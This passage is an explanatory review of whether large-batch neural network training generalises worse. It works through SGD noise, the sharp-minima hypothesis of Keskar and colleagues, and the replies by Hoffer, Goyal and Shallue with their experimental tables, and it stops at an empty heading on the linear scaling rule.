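# Large-batch training: whether it generalises worse, and whether training speed is the real limit

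## Batch size, gradient noise and what generalising worse means

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small corrections. Each correction uses a batch of examples, and the number of examples is the batch size, B. Large-batch training uses thousands or even millions of examples per correction, whereas a few hundred at most was common in the mid-2010s. Large batches let many processors work on one network at the same time. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) reported that models trained with large batches did worse on new data, and researchers have argued about the drawbacks of large batches since.

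The argument is still open. In *Accelerating Chemical Kinetics for Exoplanet Atmospheres using Neural Networks* (2026), researchers training a network to imitate atmospheric chemistry considered the generalisation problem when choosing their batch size, and described its causes as debated. Work on training language models also still cites the 2016 account as background, for instance *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026).

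### One training step

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. The training loss is the average loss over the training set, and the goal of training is to reduce it. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. If a weight's slope is positive, a small increase in that weight raises the loss. Moving every weight a short way against its slope therefore lowers the loss.

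Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every correction would be very slow, so practitioners estimate it from a random batch. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, wₜ)

Each change to the weights is called a step, or update, and wₜ are the weights after t steps. ∇ℓ(xᵢ, wₜ) is the gradient of the loss on example xᵢ, and the sum runs over the B examples in the batch. The learning rate η scales how far the weights move in each step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

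Most training modifies this formula. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum of past gradients, vₜ₊₁ = m·vₜ + gₜ, where gₜ is the batch gradient and m is a number below 1 that makes old gradients fade. Gradients that keep the same sign build up in the sum, and gradients that flip sign partly cancel. Adam, another popular method, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradient is mostly noise moves less than one whose gradient is steady. Weight decay subtracts a small fraction of each weight from itself at every step, which keeps the weights from growing large.

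The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and describes how the slopes change as the weights move. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Smith, Elsen and De (2020) explain in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that when gradient descent uses the full training set on a simple bowl-shaped loss, steps overshoot and grow without limit once the learning rate passes 2/λ. A similar limit applies to how much someone can lengthen each step to make up for the fewer steps they take with larger batches.

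Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) compared batch sizes of 128 and 4,096 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures with 50,000 training images. Counting the final partial batch, a batch size of 128 gives 391 updates per epoch and 4,096 gives 13. Over 200 epochs, that is 78,200 updates versus 2,600, although both runs process every image 200 times.

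### Why the noise falls as 1/B

The gradient of a random batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Gradient noise is the difference between the two, and it varies randomly from batch to batch. The noise averages to zero at every batch size B, so the estimate is right in expectation, but the spread of the noise changes with B.

If the gradient for a single weight on one randomly chosen example has mean G and variance σ², the sum of B independent gradients has variance Bσ², because variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by B to get the average divides its variance by B², leaving σ²/B. For all the weights together, σ² becomes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the noise in different weights' gradients varies together, and the batch gradient has covariance Σ/B. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) bases its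 theory of batch size on this law.

Suppose the true slope for a weight is 0.01, and the slope varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the slope is estimated from one example, the noise is ten times the true slope. Averaging over 128 examples reduces the noise to 0.1/√128, or about 0.009, which is roughly equal to the true slope. With 4,096 examples it is about 0.0016, and the estimate nearly always has the right sign.

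The law assumes that the examples in a batch are independent draws. McCandlish and colleagues note that when a batch is drawn without repeats from a finite set of D examples, the variance scales like 1/B − 1/D and reaches zero when the batch is the whole training set. The correction is small for CIFAR-10. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 cuts the variance by a factor of about 35, compared with 32 under the plain law.

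The learning rate multiplies the gradient's noise as well as its signal. The random part of a plain SGD step has covariance η²Σ/B, so raising B with η fixed makes the weights' path much less random, but raising both may not. Much of the later dispute is about which of these is the fair way to compare batch sizes.

### Why people want large batches

SGD steps must run one after another, because each gradient depends on the weights that the previous step produced. Within a step, though, the examples can be processed at the same time. In data parallelism, a hundred processors can each hold a copy of the network, compute gradients on a hundredth of the batch, and then combine the results into one update. A thousand processors would have less than one example each with a batch of 128, and about four each with a batch of 4,096.

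Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, write training time as the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. If there are enough processors and communication between them takes almost no time, a step takes about as long with a large batch as with a small one, so training time depends only on the number of steps. The computing bill grows with the number of examples processed, so training with a larger batch can finish sooner but cost more.

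Large batches can save a lot of training time. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier in 29 hours on eight graphics processors, using batches of 256 images. With batches of 8,192 on 256 processors, training took one hour and reached the same accuracy, so 32 times as many processors made training 29 times as fast.

Language models are trained with much larger batches, usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about 2.07 trillion tokens whose batch grew in stages from about one million tokens to about 25 million. The whole run would have taken roughly two million steps at the starting size and about 82,000 at the final size. The processors exchange gradients over a network once per step, so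 with fewer steps they also spend less time waiting for it.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines the critical batch size as the size beyond which the number of steps needed to reach a fixed loss falls much more slowly than the batch grows.

### Two meanings of "generalisation gap"

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) defines generalisation as a network's ability to make accurate predictions on new data from the same source as its training data. Researchers check this on examples held out of training, usually divided into a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and a test set for the final score.

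"Generalisation gap" has two meanings in this literature, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. The more general one is the difference between a single model's results on training data and its results on new data. *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)* (2023) uses the term this way in a derivation, for an expected difference in loss between two data sets. Keskar and colleagues used it for the fall in test performance when a large batch replaces a small one, which reached about five percentage points in their experiments. They expressly excluded the difference between training and test accuracy, which they treated as a property of the network design.

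Suppose a small-batch model gets 99% of the training images and 90% of the test images right, and a large-batch model gets 95% and 87%. The gap between training and test accuracy is nine points for the small-batch model and eight for the large-batch model, so the large-batch model is slightly better by that measure, even though its test accuracy is three points lower. Its test accuracy might be lower here simply because it has not finished learning the training set, which is an optimisation problem.

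From here on, "generalisation gap" means only what Keskar and colleagues mean by it, and "train–test gap" means the difference between one model's training and test results.

### What to hold equal

Whether a large batch does worse depends on how long each run lasts. Smith and colleagues list three common ways of deciding this.

Under an epoch budget, every batch size processes the same number of examples and uses the same amount of computation, but larger batches take fewer steps. In the CIFAR-10 example, the number falls from 78,200 to 2,600, so the large-batch run must make as much progress in each step as the small-batch run makes in thirty. The budget therefore favours small batches. It suits someone who pays by the processor-hour, or who has a fixed stock of data and can make only a limited number of passes through it.

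A step budget gives every batch size the same number of updates. If the batch of 4,096 also gets 78,200 steps, it goes through the images about 6,000 times instead of 200, which takes thirty times the computation. Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches did better under this budget, and they attributed this to the extra data processed. A step budget suits someone with plenty of hardware and a deadline. It is also the harder test of the claim that large batches are inherently bad, because a large batch would have to do worse despite processing more data.

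Training until nothing improves removes the need for a fixed budget and in principle favours no batch size, but it is hard to know when to stop. Hoffer and colleagues found that validation error could stay flat for a long time at a high learning rate while continued training still improved the final model, an improvement that appeared only after they lowered the learning rate. The stopping rule can also favour some batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, "stop after 50 epochs without progress" allows 19,550 steps without progress at a batch size of 128 but only 650 at 4,096, so it would tend to cut the large-batch run short.

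Shallue and colleagues tried to train a model at each batch size until it stopped improving, but they could not be certain they had succeeded for the smallest and largest batches. They used two small collections of greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), and tried 100 settings of the training parameters per batch size, with up to 25 hours for each setting. Small batches needed millions of steps and large ones thousands of epochs. The remaining differences between batch sizes were very small. Nobody could afford the equivalent experiment for a large language model.

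### When the batch changes the loss itself

So far, batch size has affected only how well each step estimates the gradient of one fixed loss. In the many image networks that use batch normalisation, it also affects the loss itself. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced this method in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. For each value inside the network, it computes the mean and standard deviation across the current batch, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the network's output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, so each prediction depends only on its own input.

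The batch mean is also an estimate, so its variance falls as 1/B too. In a layer with one value per image, the mean over 128 images varies by about 9% of that value's standard deviation, and the mean over 4,096 images by under 2%. A given image's normalised value therefore changes noticeably from batch to batch with 128 images, but stays almost the same with 4,096.

Goyal and colleagues point out that with batch normalisation, the training loss is an average over all possible groups of n images, where n is the number of images that share one set of statistics. Changing n therefore changes the function that training minimises. If an experiment raises the batch size from 128 to 4,096 and computes the statistics over the full batch, it changes both the gradient noise and the loss. If test accuracy then falls, it is impossible to determine from that experiment alone which change was responsible.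 Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the statistics over groups of 32 images, whatever the total batch size.

### The three positions

Keskar and colleagues argued that large batches have too little gradient noise to escape sharp minima, where the training loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly, and that models which end up there do worse on new data. Hoffer and colleagues instead attributed the worse performance to making too few updates. Goyal and colleagues argued that, at least on their image task, large batches make optimisation harder, which a larger and gradually introduced learning rate can fix. Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models and found no evidence that larger batches harm performance on new data. They concluded that the practical limit is speed, because beyond some size a larger batch no longer reduces the number of training steps.

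## The 2016 claim that large batches settle in sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues wanted to speed up training by using larger batches, which might cut training time by orders of magnitude. But practitioners had already noticed that larger batches produced models that did worse on new data. The team looked for the cause so that they could fix it, and concluded that large-batch training ends in a different kind of minimum. A minimum here is a set of weights that no small change can improve, and its basin is the surrounding region from which downhill steps lead to it.

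### How much faster a large batch could be

An appendix to their paper works out what a large batch would have to achieve. Suppose that P processors share the work. With small batches they reach only a fraction e of their combined speed, and with large batches the model assumes that they reach all of it. Let N be the number of steps a run takes to reach comparable test accuracy, with S for the small batch and L for the large one. Training time is proportional to the number of examples processed divided by the number of processors effectively at work, so the large batch finishes first if

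N_L · B_L / P < N_S · B_S / (e · P), or N_L / N_S < B_S / (e · B_L)

Keskar and colleagues give the example of a small-batch run at 20% efficiency and a large batch ten times the size. The right-hand side is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the large batch must converge in at most half as many steps. For example, 10,000 steps with batches of 256 process 2.56 million examples, and 100 processors at 20% efficiency do this as fast as 20 fully busy ones. In the same time, 100 fully busy processors get through 12.8 million examples, which is 5,000 steps with batches of 2,560. The large-batch run could make five times as many passes through the data and still finish in the same time. A remedy that required some extra epochs would therefore have been well worth having, provided that the final model was as accurate.

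### Two older ideas

The idea that noise helps training goes back at least to the 1990s. LeCun, Bottou, Orr and Müller suggested in *Efficient Backprop* (1998) that updating the weights after every example can lead to better solutions, because noisy updates can escape from a poor local minimum. Willamette University's *Online vs Batch for Non-Linear Networks*, a page of course notes, describes the same effect. Gradient descent on the full data set goes to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in, and noise makes it possible to get out. The drawback, according to the notes, is that noise keeps the weights bouncing around near a minimum, so they never reach the bottom. But as Shallue and colleagues point out, LeCun and his co-authors also remarked that people usually stop training long before the weights reach any minimum.

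The second idea is that flat minima generalise better. In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays roughly constant. They had already given the reasoning in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), where they measured how precisely a trained network's weights must be written down for it to keep working. If every weight can be off by twice as much without harm, each needs one fewer binary digit. A network in a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, and by the principle of minimum description length, simpler models tend to do better on new data.

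They tested a training method that searched for flat minima on a small two-class problem with 200 noisy training points, where no classifier could get below 9.27% error. In ten paired runs, ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and their method between 0.00 and 0.25. The method also switched off unneeded units, so the result does not show the effect of flatness alone, and the experiment did not test batch size.

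A figure in the paper by Keskar and colleagues gives a more direct reason to prefer flatness. Test data differ a little from training data, so the test loss is lowest at slightly different weights. If those weights are a distance δ away in a direction with curvature λ, the extra test loss is about ½λδ². For δ = 0.01, a curvature of 10 adds 0.0005 to the loss, and a curvature of 1,000 adds 0.05. Keskar and colleagues added to the older work the claim that small batches find flat minima because their gradients are noisy, while large batches end up in sharp ones.

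### Six networks, two batch sizes

Keskar and colleagues trained six classifiers. Two were fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. One recognised the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the other sorted pieces of recorded speech from the TIMIT collection into 1,973 classes. The other four were image networks built from two designs, a shallow one resembling AlexNet and a deep one resembling VGG. They trained each design separately on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of picture, and CIFAR-100, which has 100.

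The small batch was always 256 examples. The large batch was 10% of the training set, which is 6,000 examples for MNIST, 5,000 for the two CIFAR collections and about 72,000 for TIMIT. Both used Adam, and large-batch runs with other optimisers, including plain SGD, gave similar results. There were five runs per setting, each from different random weights. They set no limit on the length of training and stopped when the loss no longer improved. These are the average accuracies:

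| Network | Training, small batch | Training, large batch | Test, small batch | Test, large batch | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.66% | 99.92% | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 |
| TIMIT, fully connected | 99.99% | 98.35% | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 99.89% | 99.66% | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 99.99% | 99.99% | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 |
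| CIFAR-100, shallow | 99.56% | 99.88% | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 |
| CIFAR-100, deep | 99.10% | 99.57% | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 |

The large batch did worse on test data in all six cases. The deep CIFAR-100 network is the best evidence that something other than incomplete training was responsible. Its large-batch models classified slightly more training images correctly than its small-batch models, but did 5.27 points worse on the test images. The test results varied by about half a point or less between runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation either.

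The speech network is much weaker evidence. Its large-batch runs also fitted the training data less well, and their training accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.03 for the small batch. Some of these runs probably stopped before they had fully fitted the training set, so poor optimisation could explain at least part of the 4.57-point gap.

Keskar and colleagues considered four possible causes: overfitting, attraction to saddle points (places where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions), a tendency to go straight to the minimum nearest the start, and convergence to a different kind of minimum. They argued that their data supported the last two. When a model overfits in the usual way, its test accuracy peaks and then falls as training continues. Their curves had no such peak, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

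### Measuring sharpness

The eigenvalues of the Hessian would measure sharpness directly, but computing them was too expensive for these networks. Keskar and colleagues instead searched a small neighbourhood of the final weights w for the highest training loss L they could find:

φ = 100 × [max L(w + y) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)], where |yᵢ| ≤ ε(|wᵢ| + 1) for every weight i

Here y is the change to the weights, and ε sets the size of the neighbourhood. With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.5 can move by at most 0.0015. The optimisation routine that searched for the maximum ran for only ten iterations, because each evaluation of the full loss was slow, so the values it found may understate the true maximum.

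For the deep CIFAR-100 network, φ averaged 12.8 with the small batch and 421.8 with the large one. Both kinds of model classified nearly all the training images correctly, so L(w) was presumably close to zero. In that case φ/100 is roughly the rise in the loss, which was about 0.13 for the small batch and 4.2 for the large. Random guessing among 100 classes gives a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. Changing each weight by about a thousandth, in the worst combination, therefore raised the large-batch model's loss almost to the level of random guessing.

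The other networks showed the same pattern. At ε = 0.001 the large-batch value was between 9 and 220 times the small-batch value. The search might have been picking out one unusual direction, so Keskar and colleagues repeated it within random 100-dimensional subspaces of the weights. The large-batch values were still 12 to 84 times the small-batch ones. They also plotted the loss along the straight line through a small-batch and a large-batch solution, and it rose much more steeply around the large-batch one. Around the large-batch minima, the loss climbed quickly in only a small share of directions, for example 5%, and was fairly flat in most others.

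Sharpness also changed differently during training for the two batch sizes. Early on, while the loss was still high, it was similar for both. As the loss fell, sharpness rose rapidly in the large-batch runs, while in the small-batch runs it stayed about level and then declined.

These results show that large-batch models were both sharper and less accurate, but it is less clear that the amount of sharpness matters. On MNIST, the large-batch model was 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one but only 0.22 points less accurate on the test set. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, the large-batch model was 9 times as sharp and 3.13 points less accurate. Comparisons between different networks and tasks are rough, but these figures do not fit a simple rule that more sharpness means a larger accuracy gap. Researchers later disputed whether sharpness can explain test accuracy at all.

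### The threshold, the warm starts and the distance travelled

Keskar and colleagues had three further experiments that pointed to noise as the reason for the difference.

They trained two of the networks at a range of batch sizes, for 100 epochs each. Test accuracy dropped sharply beyond a batch size of about 15,000 examples for the speech network and about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network. Sharpness rose with batch size, but markedly more slowly after around the same point. They took this as the batch size at which the noise becomes too weak to move the weights out of their starting basin.

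Every run lasted 100 epochs, so runs with larger batches also made fewer updates. On CIFAR-10, a batch size of 500 gives 10,000 updates, and a batch size of 5,000 gives 1,000. A threshold would appear in this experiment if noise were essential, but also if 1,000 updates were too few.

The warm-start experiment tested when in training the small-batch noise is needed. Keskar et al. trained a network with batches of 256 for 100 epochs and saved the weights after each one. They then trained from each set of saved weights for another 100 epochs with the large batch. Runs started from the first few epochs reached sharp minima and were no more accurate than ordinary large-batch runs. Runs started after a certain number of epochs reached flatter minima, with test accuracy comparable to that of small-batch training. They interpreted this to mean that small-batch training had by then explored enough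 to find a flat basin, and that large-batch training only needed to descend to the bottom of it.

This is good evidence that large batches do not damage a model that is already in a good region, and that the early part of training matters most. It is weaker evidence about noise, because the runs that started from later weights had been through both more noise and more updates, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. One epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 takes 196 updates, so a run that started from the weights of epoch 50 already had 9,800 small-batch updates. Training for 100 epochs with batches of 5,000 takes only about 1,000 updates, roughly as many as five small-batch epochs.

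The third piece of evidence was that the small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from the initial weights as the large-batch ones, which fits the idea that large batches go to the nearest minimum. Keskar and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear why stopping close to the start should itself be harmful, and suggested that sharpness was the missing part of the explanation. The number of updates matters here too, because a run that takes fewer steps of similar length will usually not get as far.

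### How noise could favour flat minima

Keskar and colleagues proposed that noise in the gradient eventually pushes the weights out of sharp basins, until they reach one flat enough that the noise can't dislodge them. With a large batch, they argued, the noise is too weak to do this, and the weights stay in the first basin they enter. They inferred this mechanism from the end results and did not observe a run leaving a basin.

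A simple calculation shows what the mechanism requires. Take one weight w in a bowl-shaped loss ½λw², trained by plain SGD with learning rate η, and let the gradient noise have variance s²/B. Each step shrinks w by a factor of 1 − ηλ and adds fresh noise. Once the weight's variance V has settled, it satisfies

V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s²/B

If ηλ is small, this gives V ≈ ηs²/(2λB), and the average height above the bottom of the bowl, ½λV, is about ηs²/(4B). Doubling the batch halves this height, as the hypothesis requires. But the height does not depend on λ, so noise of a fixed strength lifts the weight equally high in a sharp bowl and a flat one. If the noise is instead stronger where the loss is more curved, with s² = cλ for some constant c, the average height becomes ηcλ/(4B), which is greater in sharper bowls.

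Later work found that SGD noise behaves roughly like this. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) showed that the noise in neural networks is closely related to the Hessian, and concluded that SGD leaves sharp minima much faster than it would with equally strong noise spread evenly over all directions. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) simulated escapes from a minimum 100 times for each setting, and found that the escape rate depended exponentially on sharpness, batch size and learning rate. The preference for flat minima was far weaker when evenly spread artificial noise replaced SGD's own.

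*The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) tests more directly whether noise can drive weights out of a sharp minimum. The researchers used full-batch gradient descent to find a sharp minimum, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable for full-batch descent, so only noise could drive the weights out. Within ten steps of SGD, the weights had reached a region of high loss in every model they examined. The test does not show whether this happened in the 2016 experiments, where the small-batch runs did not start from a sharp minimum. Escaping the minimum is also only part of the proposed explanation, since the weights must then find a flatter minimum that does better on new data.

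More recent research suggests that noise may keep the weights from entering sharp regions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, says that sharpness tends to rise during full-batch gradient descent until the largest Hessian eigenvalue reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This is the stability limit for a bowl-shaped loss. With small batches, sharpness usually levels off at a lower value. The review concludes that SGD tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch descent at the same learning rate, although some kinds of label noise can reverse the effect.

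Andreyev and Beneventano offer a reason in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024). Each SGD step follows the gradient of one batch, so stability depends on how curved that batch's own loss is in the direction of the step. They call the average of this curvature over batches Batch Sharpness, and found that it settles at 2/η during SGD. A batch's loss tends to be more curved along its own gradient than the full training loss is in its sharpest direction, so training reaches the limit while the sharpness of the full loss is still below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the size of that difference.

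These results support the observation that smaller batches lead to flatter solutions. They also show that the learning rate matters as much as the batch size, because the sharpness limit of 2/η is 20 when η is 0.1 and 200 when η is 0.01. A large batch with a higher learning rate should reach a flatter solution, so a comparison at one fixed learning rate cannot show how sharp large-batch solutions have to be. These figures do not carry over directly to the networks Keskar and colleagues trained, because the limit applies to plain gradient steps and they used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight.

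### The attempted remedies

If sharp minima were the problem, a method that avoided them should close the gap. Keskar and colleagues tried several.

The most successful was data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. They flipped pictures horizontally, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a fifth of their size. For the four image networks they compared large and small batches, both with augmentation:

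| Network | Test, small batch | Test, large batch | Large-batch sharpness without augmentation | Large-batch sharpness with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 83.63% | 82.50% | 707 | 232 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 89.82% | 90.26% | 925 | 469 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 54.55% | 53.03% | 259 | 104 |
| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.05% | 65.88% | 422 | 271 |

With augmentation, large-batch accuracy came within about 1.5 points of small-batch accuracy on the shallow networks and exceeded it on the deep ones. On the deep CIFAR-100 network, augmentation raised large-batch accuracy by eight points and did not change small-batch accuracy. It also reduced the sharpness of the large-batch minima by a factor of 1.6 to 3, but their sharpness remained far above the 9 to 30 that small batches had reached without augmentation.

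Keskar and colleagues counted this as a partial success, because the remaining sharpness suggested that the models would be sensitive to images outside both the training and test sets. But the result fits poorly with their explanation, because if sharp minima cause poor test accuracy, models in minima this sharp should still have done clearly worse. Shallue and colleagues concluded from the same figures that augmentation had eliminated the difference in quality, which slightly overstates the result for the shallow networks.

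Conservative training, the second remedy, does more optimisation on each batch before moving on to the next. It looks for weights w that minimise L_B(w) + (μ/2)‖w − wₜ‖², where L_B is the loss on the current batch, wₜ are the current weights and μ sets the penalty for moving far from them. The experiments used three Adam iterations per batch, with μ = 0.001. Large-batch accuracy improved on five of the six networks, by 4.7 percentage points on the deep CIFAR-100 network, and fell by about half a point on the sixth. Small-batch training was still more accurate except on MNIST.

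Higher accuracy did not come with lower sharpness here either. On the speech network, test accuracy rose from 59.45% to 61.94% while sharpness tripled, from 311 to 928. Conservative training also updates the weights three times per batch instead of once, so its gains are consistent with the original large-batch runs having made too few updates.

The third approach was to look for robust solutions directly, by minimising the highest loss within a small distance of the weights. This would have penalised sharpness itself, but each step would have required solving a very large optimisation problem, which would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead tried two less computationally demanding methods that make a model robust to changes in its inputs. Adversarial training adds examples altered to mislead the model, and stability training penalises outputs that change when the input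 is slightly distorted. Neither improved test accuracy or reduced sharpness.

They also suggested starting with small batches and switching to large ones later, gradually or all at once. Their warm-start runs had shown that this could work, but they left it for future research.

### Other differences between the runs

Shallue and colleagues later raised several objections to the design of the 2016 experiments. The main comparison used only two batch sizes per network, so it could not show how accuracy changes between or beyond them. The threshold experiment partly addresses this gap, but it covers two networks and gives larger batches fewer updates.

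A more serious objection is that both batch sizes used the same learning rate. A rate that suits a batch of 256 may be too low for a batch of 5,000, whose gradient is more reliable and can support a longer step. Adam partly corrects for this, because its steps get longer when the noise shrinks. Going from 256 to 5,000 examples reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 4.4, so Adam could lengthen a typical step by at most roughly that much, but the number of steps per epoch falls by a factor of almost 20. Only tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size could show how well the large batch could do.

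Batch normalisation is another possible cause. All six networks used it, and Shallue and colleagues presume that its statistics came from the full batch. If so, the small-batch and large-batch runs were minimising different loss functions, and the large-batch runs lost a source of randomness unrelated to gradient noise. Hoffer and colleagues found that computing the statistics over larger batches can by itself lower test accuracy. They also reran three of the six networks with different normalisation, learning rates and training lengths.

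## The reply that large batches need more updates or larger steps

Hoffer and colleagues agreed that large batches did worse on test data under the usual settings, but thought the settings caused the gap. They raised the learning rate, changed how batch normalisation worked and gave the large batches more updates. With all three changes, large batches did about as well as small ones on six image networks.

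### A slow random walk

They began with the distance the weights travel. The weights can be pictured as a particle wandering over a hilly landscape whose height is the training loss. On flat ground, a random walker's typical distance from the start grows as √t after t steps. Hills slow the walker down, and physicists had already worked out by how much for landscapes in which the loss varies more between points that are further apart. To get a distance d from the start, the walker must cross barriers whose height is about d^(α/2), where α describes how fast the variation grows. The time needed to cross a barrier rises exponentially with its height, so t is about exp(d^(α/2)). Solving for d gives

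d ~ (log t)^(2/α)

Hoffer and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during the first phase of training, before the learning rate dropped. At every batch size, the distance grew roughly as log t, which corresponds to α = 2. To test the model separately, they moved a network's initial weights by various distances in 1,000 random directions. The spread of the loss grew in proportion to the distance, as α = 2 requires.

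Under logarithmic growth, the distance increases by the same amount with each tenfold increase in steps. Over the same number of epochs, a run with batches of 4,096 makes about a thirtieth as many updates as a run with batches of 128, so it ends about one and a half of those increments short. The distance also grew more slowly at large batch sizes. The team argued informally from the logarithmic growth that reaching a minimum of width d means travelling at least a distance d, which takes about exp(d) steps. They still assumed that flat minima do better on new data, but gave a different reason why large batches miss them.

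The random-walk argument by Hoffer and colleagues is weak. One reviewer of the paper was not sure that the diffusion process had anything to do with sharp or flat minima, and another thought the connection to random-walk theory very loose. Later in 2017, Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro found the same logarithmic growth in logistic regression on separable data, as Hoffer and colleagues note in the final version of their paper. The loss in logistic regression is convex, so it has no barriers to cross. Logarithmic growth is therefore poor evidence that barriers slow the weights down, and the case for more updates depends on the training experiments.

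### The square-root rule

Hoffer and colleagues wanted the random part of each step to have the same covariance, η²Σ/B, at every batch size, which requires η²/B to stay constant:

η ∝ √B

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 examples multiplies the learning rate by √32, or about 5.7, and lengthens the average step by the same factor. The team considered this unimportant because they found that the average step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random part. However, they had to limit the size of the gradients in the first few iterations to stop training from diverging.

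Hoffer and colleagues also tried restoring the noise without lengthening the average step. They kept the learning rate unchanged and multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1 and variance proportional to the batch size. This worked about as well as the higher learning rate, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the noise itself, as Keskar and colleagues would have expected. It is therefore evidence against the view that only the number of updates matters. Other kinds of noise, such as randomly switching off units or corrupting labels, did not reduce the generalisation gap. Hoffer and colleagues point out that these change the pattern of the noise as well as its strength, so they cannot reproduce the noise of a small batch.

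### Ghost batch normalisation

Their second change keeps the randomness that small batches bring to batch normalisation. With a batch of 4,096 images it works like this:

1. Split the batch into 32 "ghost" batches of 128 images.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each value inside the network separately for each ghost batch, and normalise every image with the statistics of its own ghost batch.
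3. Apply the same learned scale and shift to all the images.
4. Average the gradients over all 4,096 images and make one update.
5. Add the statistics to the running averages that the network will use after training, with weights that decay from one ghost batch to the next, as if the ghost batches had arrived in turn.

The last step differs from common software of the time, which weighted every part of the batch equally. Hoffer and colleagues found that equal weighting made test results worse. They also remark that many people were already using a version of the method unintentionally, because when training runs on several processors, each processor often normalises only its own images to save communication.

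A reviewer asked why noisy estimates of the mean and variance should help at all, and suspected "a failing of Batch Norm rather than SGD".

### Giving large batches as many updates

The third change stretches the training schedule. Where the original schedule has a phase of e epochs, the new one has e × B_L/B_S epochs, with B_L the large batch size and B_S the small one. Both runs then make the same number of updates at each learning rate. The large batch was always 4,096. The small batch was 128, except for the wide ResNet, where it was 256. The changes are cumulative from left to right:

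| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost batch normalisation | More updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
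| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

For VGG on CIFAR-10, the large batch was 8.2 percentage points less accurate than the small one. The higher learning rate recovered 4.5 of those points, and ghost batch normalisation recovered another 2.9. With the extra updates as well, the large batch was 0.7 points more accurate than the small one. In the final column, the large batch is more accurate on five networks and 0.13 points less accurate on the wide ResNet.

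Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap comes from making too few updates and not from the batch size, but their figures only partly support this. The first two changes add no updates, yet together they closed between 45% and 90% of the gap, depending on the network. Only the remainder needed longer training. It is also unclear how well longer training would have worked on its own. A reviewer asked for that experiment, but the table does not include it.

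The final column has another weakness as evidence about batch size. The small-batch models trained for their original number of epochs, while the large-batch models trained for 16 or 32 times as many. The small-batch models might also have improved with more training, so the comparison shows that large batches can reach the usual small-batch accuracy, but not that they can reach the best accuracy possible with small batches.

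Closing the gap this way takes much more computation. If a run uses a batch 32 times larger for the same number of updates, it processes 32 times as many examples, and it takes just as long even with enough processors to make each large step as fast as a small one. A reviewer observed that the need to train longer with large batches "in a sense negates their purpose". Hoffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had left open whether large batches could save any time.

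### The linear scaling rule

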